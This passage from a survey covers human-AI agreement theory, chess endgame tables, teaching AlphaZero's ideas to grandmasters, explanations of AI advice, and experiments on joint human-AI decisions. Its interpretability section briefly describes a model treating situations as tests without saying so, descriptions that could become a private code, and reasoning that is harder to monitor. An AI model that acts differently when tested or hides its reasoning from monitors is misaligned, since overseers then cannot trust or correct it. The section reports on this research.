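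This result extends to other families of rules that meet a "weak learning" condition, which requires that whenever some rule using all the evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one partner's evidence also beats it, at least slightly. This condition is weaker than the one used by Frongillo and colleagues, and weighted sums always meet it. But the guarantee compares the partners only with the best rule in the family. In the example with two hidden bits, the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the partners meet the guarantee without learning anything.

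### Many tasks and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, is much less optimistic. He is interested in whether people and AI systems can agree on objectives such as honesty and privacy, and he doesn't assume a common prior. In his model, *N* partners must come within ε of each other on each of *M* tasks. He proves that in some cases this takes at least on the order of

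*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits, however well the partners reason. For one doctor, one AI and one question, agreement within one percentage point needs only about 27 bits by this formula, leaving out a constant. The total becomes a serious obstacle when there are very many objectives or partners, and Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI instead of trying to specify all of them.

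Different priors can make things hard even for two partners. Let *D* be the number of possible situations and ν the distance between the partners' priors, meaning the smallest total change in beliefs that would give them a common one. Nayebi considers partners who first build a common prior by a particular method, using messages in which each bit can shift the odds only by a limited factor. In the worst case, they need at least on the order of

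*M* × *N*² × (*D*ν + log(1/ε))

bits. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, there are about a billion possible situations. With a prior distance of 0.1, a doctor and an AI with two tasks would need about 860 million bits, again leaving out a constant. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, that would take about 2.7 years of non-stop talking. Aaronson's conversations stay short however much the partners know, but only because they start from a common prior.

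Nayebi also lets people and AI systems compute at different speeds. Both have to imagine possible situations and evaluate them, and the time for a whole conversation is a very large number of steps multiplied by their combined time per step. If a doctor needs a minute to imagine a case and another to evaluate it, while the AI needs a millisecond for each, a step takes 120.002 seconds. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only 0.002 seconds per step.

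The number of steps is the bigger problem. In one of Nayebi's examples, two partners who already have a common prior only have to come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, while passing moderately well for ideal reasoners. His formula gives a step count about 19 trillion digits long. That is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't rule out a practical method. He does prove that the number of steps for methods of this kind must grow exponentially in the worst case, when the partners' priors differ over some very rare situation.

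These results are compatible with the optimistic ones. Collina and colleagues let the partners learn from many outcomes and guarantee agreement on most days, while Nayebi asks what the hardest problems require. A radiology department that later gets biopsy results is closer to the first case. People deciding what an AI should value are closer to the second, since they won't later get a result that shows whether they were right.

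### What a large gap in expertise breaks

A human and an AI may share a common prior despite a large gap in expertise. Aaronson points out that when two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their education, and they may have had the same prior before that. By this argument, a model's ten million scans and a doctor's training are different evidence rather than different priors, and exchanging opinions is meant to pool that evidence.

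The doctor's more immediate problem is that she doesn't know how the AI's figures depend on its evidence. The human with the house surveys could decode the AI's estimate only because she knew which survey they shared and how the AI had used it. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies several unstated assumptions of this kind in Aumann's proof, including that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates it in the standard way. A track record can replace this knowledge for common cases, but not for a rare disease.

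A gap in expertise makes dishonesty harder to detect. Aumann assumes that the partners trust each other's statements, and a dishonest expert could easily mislead a listener who responds as strongly as Bob should. A calibration check would expose a system whose 90% predictions come true only half the time, but not one that gave the average rate of the disease as every patient's risk. That system would be perfectly calibrated while concealing everything it had learned about the individual.

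People can also have reasons to delay sharing what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck discuss prediction markets, which pay traders for improving a shared forecast. Traders earn most by revealing their evidence early if it is a substitute for other traders' evidence, and late if its value depends on being combined with theirs. A hospital that rewarded doctors for how much they improved the AI's answer could create the same incentive to wait.

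The weaker partner's ability to update is the least reliable of the three. People give nearly equal weight to partners with unequal expertise and often count shared evidence twice, and no doctor will go through hundreds of rounds of exchanging opinions for one patient. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning. When the gap in expertise is large, the stronger partner is often right to suspect this of the weaker one.

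However, the stronger partner can do much of the updating. With the 34 patients, the doctor only has to give her opinion before seeing the AI's. An AI that has learned how the two sets of opinions relate can then get every case right, and the doctor only has to accept its answer. Her role is then mostly to supply evidence rather than to judge, and this works only if her first estimate conveys what she knows. In the transplant example it doesn't, so she would have to tell the AI the patient's tissue type, which she might not think to mention unless she knew why it mattered.

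## Explaining machine knowledge to people

Knowing an AI system's reasons could help a doctor see which facts to pass on. She could also check whether the reasons fit her patient, and she might learn enough from them to need less help next time. All of this requires reasons that a person can follow, and chess programmers found out long before the current neural networks that a machine may not have any.

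### The human window

In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, took his table of perfect play for king and queen against king and rook to a conference in Toronto. Two masters failed to beat it there: Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. In Donald Michie's account, quoted by van Emden and Vellino, the masters wanted to know the main ideas behind the table's defence, but not even Thompson could tell them, because the table contained no ideas, goals or plans. Michie called the missing part a "conceptual interface".

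For a person to follow a method, it has to be intelligible, meaning they can see why its moves help to win, and executable, meaning they can carry it out. The table is executable because a person could look up every move in a printed copy, but the entries don't show how a move leads to checkmate, and some of the moves look wrong even to a master. A search of the whole game tree is intelligible because it needs only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other, but nobody can carry it out, since people can keep only a few layers of moves and replies in mind. Michie's human window contains the methods between these extremes of memory and calculation that are both intelligible and executable.

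Michie was worried about machines that people have to supervise. His example was a rolling mill at the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, where hot slabs pass through a series of rollers that must run at precisely matched speeds to avoid very expensive stoppages. The company replaced manual control with a computer. The results were disappointing, so it brought the operators back to supervise the computer, with the power to override it. The operators could not understand how the line behaved under automatic control. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was doing better than they could. Later they learned to stand back, and then failed to intervene when they were needed.

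The story comes without figures, but it shows why telling people to trust a machine more, or less, may not be enough. The operators had no way to tell when they needed to step in. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) insists that both computers and people should be able to interpret a system's rules. Otherwise, it argues, automating critical functions such as air-traffic control or warnings of nuclear accidents is dangerous.

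Requiring a system to use rules that people can follow could make it less accurate. The aims that chess players use against each other are easy to understand, but they were not good enough to beat Thompson's table. Better rules of this kind might still exist, and one way to find out was to let strong players study the table or practise against it.

### Learning from a perfect opponent

Also in 1977, Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the table. The starting position was one of the hardest in this ending, needing 31 moves to win against perfect defence. Browne had 50 moves and two hours, and he failed. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from almost the same position, rotated on the board, and won on the fiftieth move.

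Jansen's *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (1992) compared Browne's moves with the best ones. A mistake is a move that delays the win, and its size is the number of extra moves.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Moves Browne played | 45 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 12 | 12 |
| Extra moves they cost | 23 | 19 |
| Average cost per move played | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Result | Too late to win within 50 moves | Won on move 50 |

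Browne made as many mistakes as before, but they added only 19 moves to the minimum of 31, compared with 23 the first time. He therefore needed 50 moves instead of 54, which was just enough. Jansen doubts that Browne had learned much. The two games were similar until about move 31, and Browne may have been a little lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win.

Chess books would not have taught him perfect play. When Jansen checked the analysis in two endgame books against the table, it was mostly right for positions within about ten moves of the win. The analysis of the two deeper positions wasted about half a move per move on both sides. Jansen also had an international master play several games before and after studying this ending. His records show that, against programs that always defended perfectly, the master wasted an average of 1.00 moves per move before studying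 and 0.99 afterwards. At that rate a player gets no closer to winning. (He did improve, from 1.25 to 0.94, against programs that sometimes chose a weaker defence in the hope of confusing him. The games began from different positions, so these are rough comparisons.)

One explanation Jansen suggests is that people learn chess by playing other people. A rule of thumb can work well against opponents who share the player's misunderstandings but be useless against a table of correct moves.

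John Roycroft, a leading scholar of chess endings, studied a harder ending, two bishops against a knight. Endgame books held that the side with the knight could draw by using a well-known defensive set-up, until Thompson's computer showed that the bishops always win. No human knew how, so nobody could teach Roycroft. He studied the ending and then took tests of how well he could play it, as he describes in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded from the results that he had at least partly mastered the ending but could not master all of it.

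Roycroft also tried to put what he saw into words. He divided one of the longest wins into five phases, and *EG*, the magazine he edited, published detailed descriptions of how to win, developed through long work with Thompson's database. Such work could be useful to players who had never used the database. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared using published computer analysis and won, but that endgame databases had otherwise had little effect on how grandmasters played.

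For the next ending, queen against two bishops, Michie and Hayes-Michie sent 13 grandmasters a perfect 71-move win by the queen's side and asked them to describe its main phases, with Roycroft's five phases as a model. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had overawed the grandmasters, though some may have been busy.

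People similarly struggle to explain their own skills. Michie and Hayes-Michie argue that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words, which is why a master teaches an apprentice mostly through well-chosen examples. Their project therefore developed programs that form concepts from examples and let a person name those concepts. One program, CIGOL, received two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. Its first proposed rule was far too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent".

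### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its concepts, if that is the right word, are patterns in the activity of a neural network, not written rules that people could read. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts that people lacked and teach them to four top grandmasters.

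The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number in a layer of the network. If *z* is the layer's activity for some position, the weighted sum *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. So for each position the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight that satisfied

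*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(weaker line)

at every step along the lines. Keeping the total small sets most of the weights to zero, which helps to isolate a single idea. To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless. The researchers first kept only those they could teach to another network. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose the teacher's moves in new positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reproduce those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

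The grandmasters began by solving four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
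|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 out of 52 to 24. Nobody had described the concepts to them in words, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

In one puzzle, the obvious move was to put a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then brought it back to that square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the king's cover. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, which works only because the pawn has moved. The grandmaster had played the obvious move and called the detour clever when he saw it. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two afterwards.

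The teaching failed for a second concept, which involved fighting for space with fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent while leaving one's own king less protected than usual. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize the king's safety more than AlphaZero does. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then played something else, so some may have learned an idea without trusting it enough to use it.

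The gains are encouraging, but four people and about 13 puzzles each are not much evidence. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. It did include this comparison for networks, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned the concepts much more slowly. The four grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, chosen partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach. An average club player would probably learn much less from the same training.

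Go provides evidence about many more people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Play improved markedly after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than earlier ones.

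Because a program did the scoring, a player could raise the average score by memorising the openings that programs prefer. The rise in novel moves suggests players did more than this, but a study of past games can't show what they understood. They also had unusually good conditions for learning. A Go player can spend years testing alternative moves on a program every day and seeing how each changes the estimated chance of winning, while a doctor deciding about one patient may get a single explanation and have a minute to read it.

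### Explanations attached to advice

Explanations of an AI's advice often fail to improve the decisions people make with it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as they were helped them. Its advice made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

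Fok and Weld, who both worked on that study, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations only show which words or features influenced the system, which isn't enough to verify an answer because wrong answers have influences too. A red circle around part of a CT scan shows a radiologist where to look. That helps if she can recognise a bleed there, but if the bleed is too faint for her to see, she still can't verify the answer.

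An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how explanations can seem to help without making people more discerning. Participants received advice based on more than one kind of input, either as one combined recommendation or as a breakdown, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions, in which people followed right advice or corrected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with the breakdown. Only the second gain was statistically significant.

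Splitting the results by whether the AI was right reveals where the gain came from.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Corrected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The second difference could easily be chance, and the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If both differences are taken at face value, and *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, explanations change the share of appropriate decisions by

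4.7*q* − 2.3(1 − *q*)

percentage points. This is positive whenever the AI is right more than about a third of the time. A general push towards accepting advice will therefore look like better judgement as long as the AI is usually right, and the better the AI, the better the push will look.

Such a push can help. In the kidney trial, doctors went wrong mostly by rejecting good advice, so a persuasive explanation would probably have prevented more wrong diagnoses than it caused. But a hospital could get much the same effect by telling its doctors to follow the system more often. And if the doctors are there to catch the system's mistakes, explanations that make them agree more readily defeat that purpose.

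*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to keep people from accepting wrong answers, which are getting them to consider the evidence themselves and helping them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Fok and Weld's argument supports the first, as do results from a language model experiment reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). In that experiment, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people accepted fewer wrong answers when the response cited sources, or when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself. Readers can open a source or notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

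Contradictions may become a less useful sign of error as the gap in expertise grows, because a more capable model is likely to make fewer contradictions that a layperson can spot. Its mistakes will tend to occur in arguments that seem coherent.

Other ways of making people more careful have had mixed results. The same review describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images with a language model's help. Some saw a permanent warning not to rely on the model, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. With each method, people accepted fewer wrong answers in at least some versions of the experiment, but in general no method made them better at both following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly.

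### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model's written explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out how it did by examining the network itself. The most ambitious aim is to break a whole model down into parts that people can understand and describe how those parts interact to produce its behaviour, which would bring the model within Michie's "human window", the range of complexity that people can follow.

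Anthropic's interpretability team long had a complete account of a model's mechanisms as its main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this proved difficult and that the team has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Machine knowledge is hard to explain partly because a single artificial neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated features. Researchers then have to train a second network to separate the features, so they end up studying an approximation of the first network.

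In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata thinks the field misread this evidence. He blames the confusing neurons in an early image model mostly on ordinary design flaws and weak tools. He finds that at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret once it has later design improvements, with no change in its size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

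If he is right, interpretability has a much better starting point than most researchers assumed. But people can understand each part of a system without understanding the whole. Every entry in Thompson's table was clear, yet the masters in Toronto could not learn from it how the defence worked. Someone would still have to compress the interactions among a large language model's many neurons into a few ideas that hold in most cases, as Roycroft did with his five phases. AI systems could do much of this work, but people would then have to decide whether to believe their summaries.

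A more modest approach is to translate a model's activity at one moment into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn that activity, recorded as a list of numbers, into a written description. The second receives only the description and learns to reconstruct the numbers. The researchers train the pair together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

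The second copy can't rebuild the numbers from an empty or generic description, which gives the method a test that ordinary explanations lack. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code, in which the second copy decodes a sentence differently from how a human reader would understand it. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested, and they checked important findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

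Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

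These tools were built to find out what a model is doing, which is only part of what a radiologist needs to know. Suppose a tool shows that a system flagged a bleed because of a label printed on the scan. The radiologist then has a good reason to ignore the flag. But if the tool shows that the system reacted to a faint shadow near the skull, she still has to decide whether the shadow is blood.

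## What experiments on joint decisions have found

Many experiments have compared how well people decide with and without help from AI, but only those that also test the AI alone can detect complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

### A hundred experiments pooled

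Some of these experiments measured accuracy, others the size of errors or the quality of a text. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a standard measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (pair's average score − better partner's average score) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples. If individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the better partner.

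Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 results in all.

| Results included | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Human-AI pairs did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). The typical experiment found augmentation, meaning that the pair outperformed the person alone, but not complementarity, which requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied far more than chance would explain, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular task.

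The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea for a picture or a report and leave the routine parts to the AI. Dividing the work doesn't always help, however. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes an experiment with advertisements for beauty products. Advertisements made entirely by AI attracted 19% more clicks, while those that people made and AI then edited did worse than those that people made alone.

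Results depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. Both tasks used the same type of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

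Another, simpler explanation is that the person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it and still match the better partner, so any mistake it helps them catch is a gain. Someone who is worse than the AI has to give up many of their own answers just to match it. A better AI still helps people more, though it leaves them less to add. The people judging hotel reviews gained 14 points from the AI, compared with 9 for those identifying birds. In the pooled results, pairs beat unaided people by 0.74 where the AI was better and by 0.46 where people were better.

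The AI systems in these experiments are now old. The most recent results appeared only a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. AI has since improved much faster than people have, so many tasks in the "human better alone" row have probably moved to the row below it. The average result of experiments with current systems could well be worse, unless people now use AI differently.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

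Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pooled result is too pessimistic because of how researchers designed the experiments. In the 74 papers they reviewed, the typical study gave participants one session of about 30 questions, without practice, and never told them whether they had answered correctly. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

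Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that gave people the right answer after each question. Pairs in those conditions had an estimated *g* of +0.12 relative to the better partner alone, while pairs without feedback had −0.17. Neither figure, nor the difference between them, is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its advice, with *g* at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. This would help account for the disappointing results of explanations, because feedback can teach people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers, which is hard to learn from the explanations alone.

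Berger and colleagues call this evidence correlational. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed from the others in ways that also helped the pairs. Only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Feedback is also less useful when it is late or unreliable, as is often the case in medicine. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and many patients never have a biopsy.

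### Handing over the hard cases

One experiment outside that collection did assign feedback at random. It belongs to a series in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, that tested whether people know when to hand a task to an AI. In the first study, online workers chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs. People alone were right 71.7% of the time and the AI 77.0%. Using the correct answer whenever either was right would have given 89.9% accuracy.

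Some participants could press a button to delegate a photograph to the AI, whose overall accuracy they knew. They scored 74.0%, which was not significantly better than people working alone. They would have done better by delegating everything. The researchers then simulated the reverse arrangement, in which the AI passed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. This arrangement reached 87.0% accuracy, most of the possible improvement. All but three of the 146 people in this simulation made the AI more accurate.

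A second study examined why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Those with no guidance delegated 13% of the photographs and scored 74.8%. The researchers advised another group to delegate any photograph they rated below 4. That group delegated 34% and scored 76.7%, so people were willing to use the AI. When the computer applied the same rule automatically, the score was 77.5%, about the same as the AI scored alone.

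Fügener and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their own ability. Average certainty fell as difficulty rose among photographs that most people got right, but it was unrelated to difficulty among the harder ones. Even so, participants without guidance were right 87% of the time when they felt fully certain and only 43% when they felt least certain. If that 87% also held under the automatic rule, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the photographs it received. Part of the problem may therefore be that people delegated photographs that were also hard for the AI.

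In the study of feedback, half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. They scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for those without feedback, and both groups delegated about 12% of the photographs. This suggests that feedback alone may not teach people when to rely on AI. The result isn't decisive, because the AI gave no explanations and scores were much lower than in the earlier studies, which the researchers link to the poorer work of online participants during the pandemic.

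The AI could delegate well because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried a similar approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, and questions on general knowledge, advanced science, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the majority view of three or so laypeople was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%. The best rule for choosing between them based on confidence scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone that the study was far too small to confirm.

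On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People could have helped with these questions. In one set of conversations, they were slightly more accurate than the model, and they tended to notice attempts at manipulation, while the model detected technical threats.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a lead of less than one question out of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. So people caught up with the model mainly by adopting its correct answers rather than by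 correcting its mistakes. Experts might do better, particularly on the scientific questions.

### Is working with AI a separate skill?

In most of these experiments, people saw a fixed piece of advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) instead uses conversations from ChatBench, the exam-question experiment that Kong and colleagues used to estimate overlap. In ChatBench, 667 people answered questions from a set of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

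Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone got most of the questions wrong. These gains would take the average person to nearly 80% with GPT-4o and into the low 70s with Llama, so both pairs would be more accurate than their better member alone.

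That conclusion depends heavily on how one tests the AI alone. Kong and colleagues, using the same experiment, put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 88.4%, above what people reached with its help. The estimates probably differ because GPT-4o was asked the questions in different ways. The same problem also affects Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve. They counted a question as unsolvable if the model usually failed it in a "few-shot" test, which gives a model a few solved examples before the question. In a chat, a model often works through a problem in writing and may get it right, so people could have improved simply by accepting its answer.

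One of their analyses avoids this objection by using 50 written attempts by each model at each question. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following the more accurate partner. The conversations therefore seem to have helped, though much less than the main reported gains suggest.

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the data of Bansal and colleagues, who gave people fixed advice with explanations.

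| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% |

The pairs beat both partners on all three tasks. Taking the AI's answer whenever it was right and the human's otherwise would have improved further on the better partner's score, and the pairs achieved only 38%, 36% and 21% of that possible improvement. They gained where the AI was right, but on all 23 questions that it got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The pairs' advantage on the logic questions may not extend beyond the 20 questions in the test.

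Riedl and Weidmann take this contrast as evidence that conversation allows a kind of collaboration that fixed advice does not. It may, but the two experiments also used different questions and AI systems. A fair test would randomly assign people to either converse with a model or receive fixed advice from the same model.

Their evidence that some people are better than others at working with AI is stronger. They give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and model the chance of a right answer as

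*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The correlation between people's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who answered more questions alone, which allowed a better measurement. Even at 0.64, the ability to work alone explains less than half of the variation in the ability to work with AI. Weaker people gained the most, partly because stronger people had less room to improve, and the variation between people shrank by 59%.

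To find out what good collaborators did differently, the researchers had a language model rate people's messages for signs that the writers were considering what information the AI had and what it still needed. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not clearly better alone. This fits the earlier example of the doctor who has to guess which of her observations would change the system's answer. However, a clear message can produce a good reply whatever its writer was thinking, and greetings and thanks also raised the ratings. A narrower scale that left these out produced the same pattern, but only an experiment that trained people to think this way could show that doing so improves decisions.

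### Doctors with language models

Trials with doctors have had mixed results, even when the AI alone did much better than the doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test either explanation. Doctors did benefit on the same cases from the customised version of GPT-4 in *From Tool to Teammate*.

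Access to an ordinary model has helped in other trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may account for some of the improvement.

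*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Students with GPT-4o named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and they also did better than GPT-4o alone. This surprising result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a much weaker partner can add little. But three cases are very few, and the students also had conventional reference sources, which may have given them information that the model lacked. By contrast, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, saved time on rheumatology cases but did not improve accuracy.

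A study of skin diseases shows in more detail how the AI's lead in accuracy affects joint decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches the medical literature and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before seeing CORA's answer to 82.6% after. Because everyone answered alone first, some of the gain could come from having a second look. The published counts imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%.

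In 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, and the physicians adopted its answer in 110, or 64%. The physicians were right in the other 48 and kept their answer in 31, or 65%. Overall, they ended up with the right answer in about 64% of the 219 cases, while following CORA every time would have given the right answer in 78%. If the physicians' rates stayed the same, they would do better than a system that was right in fewer than 64% of such disagreements, but worse than a more accurate one.

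The citations were a useful clue to whether CORA's answer was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong, physicians were much more likely to abandon their own right answer if they thought a source supported CORA's. They kept their answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support. In the language model experiment described earlier, however, citing sources made people accept fewer wrong answers. Citing sources seems to help people reject a wrong answer only if reading the sources reveals the mistake.

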